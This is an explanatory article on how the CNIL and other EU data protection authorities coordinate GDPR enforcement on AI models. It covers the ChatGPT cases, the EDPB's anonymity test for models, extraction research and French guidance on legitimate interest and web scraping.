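# Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL and European data protection coordination on AI models

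## How do European data protection authorities coordinate on AI, and what part does the CNIL play?

Marie-Laure Denis has chaired the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), France's data protection authority, since 2019. A law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL, which is independent of the government. It advises public bodies and companies, handles complaints, carries out inspections and imposes fines. In 2025 it had 303 staff, received 20,150 complaints and imposed fines of almost €487 million, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). A college of 18 members, including parliamentarians, senior judges and outside experts, adopts its guidelines and recommendations, so they do not represent Denis's views alone.

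The main law the CNIL enforces is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 25 May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identified or identifiable person. An organisation that decides why and how to use such data is a "controller". It needs a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent, and must be able to prove that it complies. These rules are hard to apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train the models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and some of that text is about people who have never dealt with the developer.

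Every EU country has its own data protection authority, and each could in principle read the GDPR differently. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or the Board) exists to prevent that. The heads of the national authorities meet there about once a month and vote on documents prepared by about twenty subgroups of their staff. The Board adopts guidelines and opinions, and can issue binding decisions when authorities disagree about a case. Once adopted, these texts are the Board's collective position, regardless of who drafted them.

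### The one-stop shop

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" rule, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads the company's cross-border cases, so the company does not normally have to answer to each national authority separately. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute with a binding decision. The rule does not apply to companies with no establishment in the EU, so every national authority can act against them on its own territory.

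The CNIL is usually one of the authorities that receive a draft decision when a case involves one of the largest technology companies. It received 630 draft decisions from its counterparts in 2024, 12 of which involved fines of more than €20,000, according to its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025). One of these cases ended in a €290 million fine for Uber. The Dutch authority led that case and worked closely with the CNIL.

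Denis assessed the system in written answers to the National Assembly's law committee, dated 15 January 2024, before a hearing on her reappointment (Denis, 2024, *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*). She called the Board the "first circle of cooperation" and said that cooperation under the GDPR worked but that authorities could still improve it. She wrote that thousands of complaints a year go through it smoothly, mostly without the need for a sanction. But authorities were increasingly using the dispute procedure. The Board had issued 11 binding decisions since 2018, mainly addressed to the Irish authority and concerning the big American technology companies, Meta in particular.

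Many of these companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads, and the others can influence the result only by objecting. Denis explained in another answer that the CNIL regularly asks its counterparts to open investigations, or presses them to start work quickly on complaints it has passed on. She did not accuse the Irish authority of anything, but she said that differences between national procedures had slowed cooperation and that the European Commission had proposed a regulation to harmonise some of them. The CNIL had reservations about the proposal and warned that parts of it risked overburdening authorities with procedure.

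### The ChatGPT cases

ChatGPT was an early test of how data protection authorities would handle an AI service without a lead authority. OpenAI, its American developer, had no establishment in the EU when it released the service on 30 November 2022.

The Italian authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, was the first to act. Ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, the Garante issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and instead ordered OpenAI to take a series of measures, including an information campaign in the main Italian media. This chronology appears in a later judgment of Rome's court of first instance (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). That judgment also became important for every other authority.

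In France, the matter began with complaints about ChatGPT. The CNIL had received two by 5 April, according to an AFP report in The Star, *AI bot ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023), and had five by 13 April. Blocman (2023) reported in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* that the CNIL announced a "review procedure" for the complaints that day. One came from Éric Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly, who alleged possible breaches of the GDPR. France's digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued against blocking the service. The Spanish authority also opened an investigation on 13 April. It had already asked the Board to put ChatGPT on the agenda of a plenary meeting, according to CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Racking Up Privacy Complaints in EU, Regulators Asked to Investigate*.

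By mid-April 2023, several authorities were asking OpenAI similar questions, and no rule determined which authority's conclusions would prevail. On 13 April, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) created a taskforce to help them cooperate and exchange information on possible enforcement. Its members came from all the EU's national authorities, including the CNIL. The Board spelled out the taskforce's mandate at its plenary of 16 January 2024. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists three tasks: exchanging information about dealings with OpenAI and ongoing enforcement, helping authorities coordinate their public statements, and quickly identifying the issues that needed a common approach. The taskforce had no power to take a decision against OpenAI.

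The report, dated 23 May 2024, contains "preliminary views" on investigations covering November 2022 to February 2024. The taskforce divided ChatGPT's use of personal data into five stages:

- collecting training data, whether by web scraping (the automated collection of information from public web pages) or by reusing existing datasets;
- pre-processing the data, for instance by filtering them;
- training the model;
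- handling users' prompts and producing output;
- training ChatGPT on those prompts.

A controller needs a legal basis for each stage, so a legal basis for answering a user's question does not automatically cover the earlier scraping.

OpenAI justified scraping on the basis of "legitimate interest", which does not require consent but does require weighing the company's interest against people's rights. The taskforce did not rule this out, and wrote that safeguards could tip the balance in the company's favour. 5 Essex Chambers' *First GDPR compliance report by the European ‘ChatGPT Taskforce’* (2024) quotes its examples: a developer could define precise criteria for what it collects, exclude certain kinds of data or certain sources, such as public social media profiles, and delete or anonymise personal data before training. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as information about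 health or religion. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the taskforce pointed out that data do not meet that condition merely because anyone can access them. It conceded that nobody can check every item in a huge scraped dataset, but OpenAI would still have to prove that its safeguards worked, as the law firm William Fry's summary, *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, explains.

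The taskforce was firmer about how OpenAI treats people who use the service. It said fairness means that a company cannot shift its own risks onto users. OpenAI therefore could not escape responsibility by writing in its terms that users must not enter personal data, because sooner or later someone will. The taskforce also said OpenAI must "clearly and demonstrably" inform users that it may train on what they type, as quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*. People whose data were scraped are harder to reach, and the taskforce accepted that a controller may rely on an exemption from informing each of them individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

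Accuracy was the most awkward issue. A language model generates likely text, which can be false. The taskforce accepted that the purpose of training is not necessarily to produce factual information, but users may well take the output for fact. It wanted OpenAI to warn them that the text may be biased or made up, but said such warnings "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. It did not settle what would be sufficient. When people wanted a false statement corrected, OpenAI was steering them towards erasure instead, saying that correction was not always technically feasible. The taskforce asked it to keep improving the ways people can exercise their rights.

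The taskforce's report is useful but incomplete guidance. It took thirteen months and supplied only some of the recommendations that national authorities were reportedly waiting for. Its annex contains a questionnaire that other developers could use as a checklist. In February 2025 the Board widened the taskforce's remit from ChatGPT to AI enforcement generally. BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT* still treats the 2024 findings as the main reference and mentions no binding guidance that replaces them.

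### How the cases moved to Ireland

The taskforce was needed because OpenAI had no lead authority under the GDPR, but it had one by the time the taskforce published its report. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's establishment under the GDPR. From then on, the Irish authority was the lead authority for OpenAI's cross-border cases. Several national investigations were still open, and it was unclear what should happen to them.

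The Garante continued the proceedings it had formally notified to OpenAI on 26 January 2024, three weeks before the Irish recognition. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began, had not properly informed people, had no system for checking users' ages and had failed to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante. The authority made the fine public on 20 December 2024, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported.

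OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled it. OpenAI argued that only the Irish authority could decide the case after 15 February 2024. The Garante replied that it had punished only infringements that were complete before that date and had sent the Irish authority its files on the continuing ones. The judge sided with OpenAI, relying on the Board's Opinion 8/2019, which covers companies that acquire a main establishment in the EU while a case is open. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first one has already taken its final decision. The judge found no legal basis for the Garante's distinction, which would also force a court to examine the merits, namely whether each infringement was over, before it could determine which authority had the power to act.

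The court ruled only on competence and did not reach OpenAI's other objections, so it neither endorsed nor rejected the finding that OpenAI had trained its models without an established legal basis. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts only one fine in European enforcement against generative AI, and that fine no longer stands.

Much less is publicly known about the French complaints. In a June 2023 presentation for the CNIL, Vallet (2023) mentioned complaints about ChatGPT and one procedure under way. The Tribunale di Roma noted that other authorities had handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland after February 2024, but did not name them. The CNIL may well have been one of them. On the judge's reading of Opinion 8/2019, it would have had to hand over its files unless it had already reached a final decision. The court's judgment does not bind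 the CNIL, though, and the outcome of the five complaints remains unclear.

### The formal route

The taskforce had left the general questions open, and in 2024 the Irish authority asked the Board for an opinion on several of them under Article 64(2) GDPR. That article lets any national authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission request an opinion on a matter of general application or one with effects in more than one member state. The Irish authority had practical reasons to ask, because in the months before its request it had been in discussion with Meta about plans to train a model on Facebook and Instagram users' data, and Meta had paused those plans.

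The Irish request reached the Board on 4 September 2024. As the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) records, the Irish authority argued that national authorities had no harmonised position on the issues. It asked four questions:

1. Does a model trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data?
2. How can a developer show that legitimate interest is a suitable legal basis for creating or updating a model?
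3. How can a controller show the same for using the model afterwards?
4. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, does that make later use of the model unlawful too?

The chair and the Irish authority agreed on 13 September that the file was complete, which started an eight-week period for adopting the opinion. Because the subject was complex, the chair extended the period by the further six weeks that the GDPR allows, to 20 December. During this time the Board held an event on AI models with outside stakeholders, which the EDPB (2025) lists among its highlights of the year. It adopted the opinion on 17 December, three days before the deadline.

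Authorities must take "utmost account" of an opinion of this kind, although it does not decide a case or impose a fine. Under Article 65 GDPR, if an authority does not follow an opinion, another authority concerned or the Commission can bring the matter to the Board, which can then adopt a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. The opinion itself needs only a simple majority.

The Italian case gives some idea of how much influence this kind of soft law can have. Opinion 8/2019 was also an Article 64(2) opinion. The Tribunale di Roma acknowledged that it was not a primary source of EU law but treated it as an authoritative guide to interpretation, and overturned a €15 million fine largely because the Garante had misread it. It is hard to imagine the taskforce's report having that effect. A court could find its reasoning persuasive, but the taskforce presented its views as preliminary,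 and no authority has a specific duty to follow them.

The taskforce had other advantages. It could start work within two weeks of the Italian order, when no authority had jurisdiction over the whole problem, and its members could discuss a particular company's conduct and the state of their own investigations. The Board's opinion, by contrast, answers general questions and leaves authorities to assess, case by case, whether a given model is anonymous or a given developer has a legitimate interest. An authority that follows the opinion still has to investigate, establish the facts and, in a cross-border case, get its counterparts to accept its draft decision.

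### What the CNIL did

The CNIL took part in both exercises, but it is much harder to establish whether it shaped either of them. Anne Debet, its vice-president in charge of European affairs, said in the CNIL's 2024 report that it plays "a key role" within the Board. She said only that the request for the opinion on AI models had been an occasion to collaborate with other authorities and provide clarification that people were waiting for. This is the CNIL's own account, and it does not show whether the CNIL wrote the first draft, commented on someone else's, or did something in between.

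The same report gives far more detail about the CNIL's role in other work. It names a CNIL lawyer as main rapporteur, or lead drafter, of the Board's guidelines on requests for data from foreign authorities. Since 2022, she and a Danish colleague had also coordinated the subgroup on international data transfers. The CNIL was one of the coordinators of a separate taskforce on data protection, competition and consumer law, created in March 2023. It had also requested the Board's May 2024 opinion on facial recognition at airports.

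The cooperation chapters of the CNIL's 2024 and 2025 reports mention no comparable role in the ChatGPT taskforce or in Opinion 28/2024. CNIL staff may still have helped with the drafting, since subgroup work is largely invisible from outside. But these chapters were an obvious place to mention such a role, and the CNIL did so for other work, so there is no good basis for attributing either text to it or to Denis.

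The clearest documented French contribution to the ChatGPT cases predates them and is rather indirect. The French and Swedish authorities asked the Board for Opinion 8/2019, which the court in Rome relied on when it held that the Italian case belonged in Ireland.

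## When does an AI model count as anonymous?

The Irish authority's first question to the Board was whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. This matters because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. A company can copy, sell or run an anonymous model without a legal basis, and nobody has a right to have their data erased from it. If the model is not anonymous, the GDPR covers both the model and its training data, and other companies that use the model also have duties.

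A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. It is hard to decide whether a model is anonymous because nobody can find a sentence about a particular person by reading these numbers, yet the model may be able to reproduce that sentence.

### The Hamburg argument

In July 2024, shortly before the Irish request, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Developers split training text into tokens, often only fragments of words, and the model keeps statistical relationships between them. In the authority's view, neither the tokens nor these relationships identify anyone. It argued that a chatbot assembles a fact about a person afresh when it prints one, so the output can be personal data even though the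 model is not. The authority knew that researchers had recovered training data from models, but doubted that this was possible without disproportionate effort.

On this view, people could request access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. Developers would still have to train lawfully, but unlawful training would not make it unlawful for others to use the model.

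The argument fits the fact that a model contains no record someone could look up and delete, but it relies heavily on the form in which a model holds information. A compressed text file contains no readable sentences either, and it is still personal data if anyone with ordinary software can recover them.

### The Board's test

The EDPB took roughly that line in Opinion 28/2024, although it did not mention Hamburg in its reasoning on anonymity. It wrote that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that information can relate to a person even when only a machine can read it, or when the details that come out are wrong because the model inferred them statistically. The Board therefore answered the Irish question by saying that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities have to assess each one.

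A model cannot be anonymous if its developer built it to supply personal data from its training set. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned (trained further) on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people using its training data.

For any other model, an authority has to consider the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from the parameters and the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both must be insignificant for every person whose data was used in training. The authority must take into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the time and money required, the technology available and any other information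 that would help.

This test is demanding because a model fails it if even one person's data can be recovered. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing phone numbers is not enough on its own, because it does not protect against someone who has the model's parameters.

The developer has to supply the evidence. The Board listed what an authority may examine:

- **Design:** how the developer chose its sources, removed personal data and limited memorisation, for instance through differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no individual's data can affect the model much.
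- **Audits:** whether the developer built the model as planned, including code reviews and a theoretical analysis of its safeguards.
- **Tests:** how often and how thoroughly the developer attacked its own model, and with what results.
- **Documentation:** risk assessments, advice from the data protection officer, test reports and the ratio of training data to parameters.

No item on the list is conclusive, and passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried. If poor records prevent an authority from confirming that the safeguards worked, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to prove compliance, even without recovering anyone's data from the model.

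### What researchers have recovered

The disagreement with Hamburg is partly factual, and the Board cited research on it, including *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published in final form in 2021. The researchers generated 600,000 pieces of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 that the model might have memorised. They confirmed that 604 were in the training data. Of these, 46 contained the names of people outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. The result shows that GPT-2 had kept some real people's details, but not how much of its output was copied, because the researchers had selected the 1,800 pieces for looking memorised.

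GPT-2 was small and openly available, but later work found the same problem in commercial products. The Board also cited *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data from ChatGPT, some containing personal information. At that price, it is hard to argue that extraction always takes disproportionate effort.

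*Extracting books from production language models*, a more recent paper by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues from January 2026, reports a similar result for books. They tested four commercial models on the first Harry Potter novel and recovered about 96% of it almost word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 77% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A famous novel appears many times on the internet, so this is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised a phone number that appeared once. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models keep only relationships between fragments of words.

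Together, these results are strong evidence against Hamburg's general claim. They do not show that any particular model holds a particular person's data, which is a good reason to assess models individually.

### The CNIL's method for developers

The Board addressed its opinion to authorities, and the CNIL turned the same test into a procedure that developers can follow. The CNIL had started asking about the subject before the Irish authority made its request, with a questionnaire that opened on 10 June 2024. It received 27 replies, 17 of them from private companies and two from civil society groups, according to the CNIL's *Questionnaire sur l’application du RGPD aux modèles d’IA* (2025). Sixteen respondents had mainly legal jobs, and none had a technical role in information security. The replies are therefore better evidence of what companies were thinking than of how hard models are to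 attack.

All the respondents saw some risk to privacy. Some pointed out that attacks can be expensive and require rare skills, and that an attacker often needs other data to check whether a recovered detail is true. Respondents blamed memorisation on duplicated data, unusual records, models that are large relative to their training data, and overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. In one scenario, an attacker might use a model that recommends insurance contracts to find out which contract a customer had, and the contract's clauses might reveal an illness.

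Most of these factors reappear in the CNIL's guidance, published on 22 July 2025 according to its *Artificial intelligence* page. The English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), requires an analysis for every model whose training data include personal data. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, starts by looking for warning signs. Besides the factors above, these include names or photographs in the training data, the absence of differential privacy, a model that generates text or images, and successful attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough to require attack tests, but finding none does not prove that the model is anonymous.

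In most cases the provider then has to attack its own model. The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks and recording which types of data they extract. In its example, a hospital takes a language model trained on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports from which it has removed direct identifiers. Simple queries recover personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital can stop there if it assumes the medical data are just as easy to extract. Alternatively, it can run more difficult attacks to learn how exposed the reports are, which may affect the safeguards it needs.

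The analysis can go out of date, so the CNIL recommends repeating it regularly. If someone later extracts personal data from the model, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours. The provider is not necessarily at fault if its original analysis was sound and nobody could have foreseen the new technique. In serious cases, though, the CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model.

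The CNIL also covers non-anonymous models placed inside a system, such as a chatbot, that prevents users from reaching the model or the personal data in it. The Board's anonymity test has no separate category for this situation. Use of the system may fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself does not. The provider must make it impossible to access or reconstruct the model by any means reasonably likely to be used. It can also restrict access, alter the outputs and watch for attacks. Attack tests are compulsory in this case, and the likelihood of extraction must be insignificant for each type of personal data. Even then, the CNIL (2025) states in a decision diagram only that the use "may be presumed" to be outside the GDPR.

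This could make compliance much easier for a company that only uses someone else's chatbot. It would still need a legal basis for any personal data its staff type in, but not for whatever the model memorised in training. But the company depends on the provider's analysis being right, and the CNIL recommends that providers share enough documentation for users to check that analysis.

### Tools for testing and tracing models

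Few companies have the expertise to run these tests. Researchers have published many techniques, but mostly as experimental code, and there is no standard way to run them. In June 2025 the CNIL launched PANAME, a project to build a shared library of privacy tests. Its partners are France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital platform experts at PEReN, and a research project led by the computer science institute Inria. The CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies and public bodies across the EU to try the library on their own models. Testing was due to start in April 2026, and all or part of the code was due to be published that autumn.

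Many of the tests rely on a model handling familiar data differently from unfamiliar data. A model that has memorised a record may process it with extreme confidence and almost no error. A "membership inference" test uses this difference to determine whether someone's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, knowing that a person's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

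Another CNIL tool, Genmod, released in November 2025, traces a model's ancestors and descendants using public information from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. An August 2026 update, described in the CNIL's *AI* (2026), allows the CNIL to refresh that information weekly. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, meaning one whose parameters are public, train it further, merge it with others and publish the result. If the original memorised someone's data, its descendants may have inherited the data. Genmod can help identify the models a person may need to ask about, but descent alone does not prove that a model still holds the data, so someone would have to test it.

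### How *EDPS v SRB* changes the test

The Board adopted its opinion nine months before the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that such data may be personal for an organisation that can identify the people and anonymous for one that cannot. However, the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them. It could, so it had to inform them whether or not Deloitte could identify them too.

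The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling more generally. The Board adopted them as a draft on 7 July 2026 and consulted on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Once final, they are meant to replace the 2014 guidance the Board relied on in its AI opinion. Anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them, and is no longer an "intrinsic property of the data itself", as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) puts it.

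The same model file could therefore be personal data for its developer and anonymous for a customer, but the Board set two limits. A company that processes data on a controller's behalf must adopt the controller's point of view, so a developer cannot make a model anonymous by outsourcing its operation. If a company is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify people, the data are personal for that transfer and indirectly for the company too.

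The draft also offers a more precise way to tell memorisation from general knowledge. Data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to other data or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about an individual. Data that fail one of these criteria need further analysis but are not automatically personal. For the third criterion, let *D* be the training data, *D′* the same data without one person's records, and *A* the process that turns data into a model. If *A(D)* supports an inference about that person and *A(D′)* does not, the inference relies on the person's own records. If both models support the inference equally well, it comes from a general pattern. For example, a model can correctly predict that a heavy smoker has a high risk of cancer without containing anything about that smoker.

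The Board expects AI agents to make it easier to run attacks and to gather the information needed for them. A model that qualifies as anonymous today may therefore not qualify in a few years, even if its parameters don't change.

### The same classifier inside and outside a hospital

One of the CNIL's examples is a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer in people exposed to air pollution. The model is a classifier, which sorts cases into categories instead of generating text. Its training data include patients' locations, medical histories and habits. Some areas have very few patients in the data, so an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether one of them has cancer. The CNIL considers this risk high enough to require testing the model against attacks.

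Suppose a hospital trains this classifier and lets only its doctors use it. They enter a patient's details and see "high risk" or "low risk" without the underlying score. The Board accepts that an authority may require less testing of an internal model than of a public one. The hospital still has to consider dishonest employees, hackers and accidental leaks, and its staff may have access to files that would help them identify someone. If it tests the classifier against these threats and finds the likelihood of extraction insignificant, it can reasonably argue that the model is anonymous. If the model fails the test but the system around it passes, the CNIL's separate route may still cover the doctors' use of the system.

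Then the hospital publishes the classifier for download. The parameters are identical, but anyone can now examine them, see exact scores and run unlimited queries without leaving a log. A patient's neighbour, who knows where the patient lives and roughly how old they are, may be among those who download it. A licence that forbids attacks helps only a little, because the Board does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. The hospital now needs much stronger evidence that the model is anonymous, and it cannot recall the copies if a better attack appears later. If it expects to publish, it should test the model to that standard from the start.

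If the hospital had no legal basis for using the records in training, any of the three scenarios the Board distinguished could arise.

In the first case, the hospital keeps using the classifier, which retains personal data. The unlawful training does not automatically make this later use unlawful. An authority has to decide whether training and use serve separate purposes and how far the original breach affects the later use. If the hospital relies on legitimate interest for that use, the authority takes the breach into account in its assessment. It can also order the hospital to delete the unlawfully used data or, if proportionate, the model itself.

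In the second, another clinic downloads the classifier while it still contains personal data. The clinic is responsible for its own use and should have made appropriate checks, such as finding out where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. The greater the risk to patients, the more thorough the checks should be. If a regulator has publicly condemned the training, the clinic would have difficulty claiming it did not know.

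In the third scenario, the hospital makes the classifier anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training does not affect that operation. Details that doctors enter about new patients are still personal data, but the unlawful training does not make their use unlawful either. Hamburg's position in effect puts every language model in this scenario, whereas the Board requires proof that a model is anonymous.

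The Board says authorities can still punish unlawful training after a developer anonymises the model, and can examine the anonymisation, which is itself a use of personal data. This is its answer to the objection that a developer could break the law, anonymise the model and keep the benefit. National law may be stricter. The Board pointed to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data protection rules, so a shared European test for anonymity may not produce the same outcome in every country.

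## When can a developer train on personal data without consent?

Developers need a legal basis for training on personal data even if the finished model is anonymous. A company that copies text from millions of web pages cannot ask everyone who appears in it for consent, so private developers usually rely on legitimate interest, under Article 6(1)(f) GDPR. The law does not rank this basis above or below consent, as the EDPB pointed out in Opinion 28/2024. To rely on it, a developer must pass every step of a three-step test and document how it did so. People can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the developer must then normally stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue.

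### The Board's three steps

The developer first has to identify an interest, meaning the benefit that it or someone else hopes to gain. The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The Board's examples are developing a chatbot to assist users, detecting fraud and improving the detection of security threats. A project can fail at this step if it breaks another law, such as copyright law or the EU's ban on certain manipulative uses of AI.

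Next, using personal data must be necessary. An authority asks whether it would achieve the developer's aim, and whether a less intrusive method would work just as well. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the aim, the developer fails this step. The amount of data must also be proportionate. Safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass, even if they do not make the data anonymous.

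The last step is the balancing test, which weighs the developer's interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data are used. Their interests and rights include privacy, control over their own information and freedom of expression, since people who feel watched may censor themselves. An authority considers how revealing the data are, how many people they cover, whether any are children and what could happen later, for instance if someone used the model to make deepfakes. It also considers benefits, such as easier access to healthcare or education.

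The answer depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. The Board told authorities to consider whether the data were public, where they came from, what privacy settings the site offered, whether the person had any relationship with the developer, and whether the person knew the information was online. A sentence about AI training in a privacy policy is not enough to establish that expectation, because few people can work out from it what a model might do with their data, and someone whose posts a company scrapes may never have visited the company's website. If a notice were enough, a company could create the expectation it needed by announcing its plans.

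If people's interests and rights outweigh the developer's interests, the developer can try to change the result with mitigating measures. Measures the GDPR requires anyway do not count. The ordinary right to object, for example, does not count, but letting people opt out before training starts, without giving a reason, could. The Board also suggested leaving time between collecting data and training on them, replacing names with fake ones, and deleting data on request even when the law does not require it. A developer that has to exclude certain websites to meet the necessity test cannot also count that exclusion as mitigation.

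### The CNIL's two guidance sheets

On 19 June 2025, the CNIL published one sheet on legitimate interest and another on web scraping, according to Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system*. The CNIL had opened a consultation on the drafts a year earlier. Its *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) counts 62 responses, including 28 from private companies and three from civil society associations.

The French guidance is more specific than the Board's opinion on the first step, and in some ways more generous. The CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026), the English version of the first sheet, adds scientific research, public access to information, new features for users and product improvement to the list of interests normally treated as legitimate. A commercial interest is acceptable if it is lawful and the use of data is necessary and proportionate. However, the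 CNIL excludes projects unconnected to the organisation's mission and activities, a condition the Board did not set out. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how others will use it, so the CNIL recommends stating whether the aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for internal or external use.

Interests that pass the first step can carry different weight in the third. The CNIL gives less weight to a purely commercial interest than to one that also serves society, and it considers "providing new services to its users" too vague to carry much weight. Product improvement may also be a weak argument. In a 2023 case about Meta, which the Board cited, the EU Court of Justice accepted product improvement as a possible legitimate interest but doubted that it could override users' rights, because the data use was large in scale and users could not expect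 it.

The two authorities organise safeguards differently. The Board offered a long list of possible measures and left it to national authorities to decide which ones each case required. For scraping, the CNIL separated the measures that are always mandatory:

- define precise criteria before collecting anything;
- filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank or location data;
- if filtering is not feasible, exclude whole types of site, such as those used mainly by minors;
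- delete irrelevant data as soon as someone identifies them;
- exclude sites that refuse scraping through technical means.

The additional safeguards include a default blacklist of particularly intrusive sites such as health forums, an opt-out before collection, wide publicity, and rapid pseudonymisation (replacing names and other direct identifiers). The CNIL also recommends collecting only pages that anyone can read without an account. A developer does not have to adopt all of these measures but may need some of them to pass the balancing test.

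The CNIL also goes further than the Board's opinion in indicating how particular cases would probably be decided. For example, an online coaching platform cannot train a chatbot on clients' conversations without their consent, because clients expect confidentiality. Collecting online images indiscriminately for a vague purpose, without excluding any sites or protecting against memorisation, would probably fail the balancing test. A text generator trained only on content that people have clearly chosen to make public would generally pass, provided the developer also respects copyright, limits memorisation and lists its sources.

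### Websites that refuse scraping

Many websites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated programs should stay away from, but a scraper can ignore it. Others use a CAPTCHA, a test designed to let people through and keep programs out.

The Board's 2024 opinion lists respecting robots.txt as a possible mitigating measure. After the consultation, the CNIL made respecting both robots.txt and CAPTCHAs compulsory because they are widespread and clearly express a site's opposition to scraping. It also considers that scraping a site that opposes it in this way cannot fall within people's reasonable expectations.

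One respondent said that developers could exclude sites with technical blocks but had no practical way to exclude those that object only in their terms of use. The CNIL kept respect for these terms as a recommendation, but noted that they may still bind a developer under contract law. It is less consistent about how they affect people's expectations. The summary in the CNIL's *AI system development* (2026) lists terms of use among the restrictions that put scraping outside what people expect, which would make ignoring them risky even though the CNIL does not formally forbid it.

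The Board has since moved closer to the CNIL. In July 2026 it adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which treats excluding sites that clearly oppose scraping as part of data minimisation, a general GDPR duty. The Board is slightly softer than the CNIL on expectations, saying that people who know a site blocks bots are "less likely" to expect scraping. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) calls the draft largely consistent with the Board's existing positions, but its treatment of sites that oppose scraping is a noticeable change from the opinion.

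The CNIL said in June 2025 that it was actively involved in drafting the Board's scraping guidelines. The example of the acceptable text generator appears almost word for word in both authorities' texts. The CNIL's English version is dated January 2026, six months before the Board adopted its draft, so the Board may have borrowed the example from the CNIL, although the CNIL could have taken it from an earlier shared draft.

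A robots.txt file expresses the wishes of the site's owner, who may welcome scraping even if the site's users would hate it. The Board's draft states that the absence of such a file does not mean anyone has consented. The developer still has to do the rest of the assessment.

### A chatbot trained on public forums

Suppose a company plans to scrape ten years of posts from public DIY forums to build a chatbot that answers questions about home repairs.

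The company's interest in helping users with repairs is lawful and specific, and the company really intends to launch the product. An interest in "developing artificial intelligence" would be too vague.

The company has to do more to show that scraping the posts is necessary. It needs the repair advice, but probably not usernames, email addresses or the section where new members introduce themselves. It should collect only the repair sections and filter out anything formatted like a phone number or email address. It should also check whether repair manuals or computer-generated text would work as well. A small pilot study, which the CNIL recommends for testing design choices, could show whether forum posts help the chatbot understand how ordinary people describe a leaking boiler. If they make no difference, the company has no good reason to scrape them.

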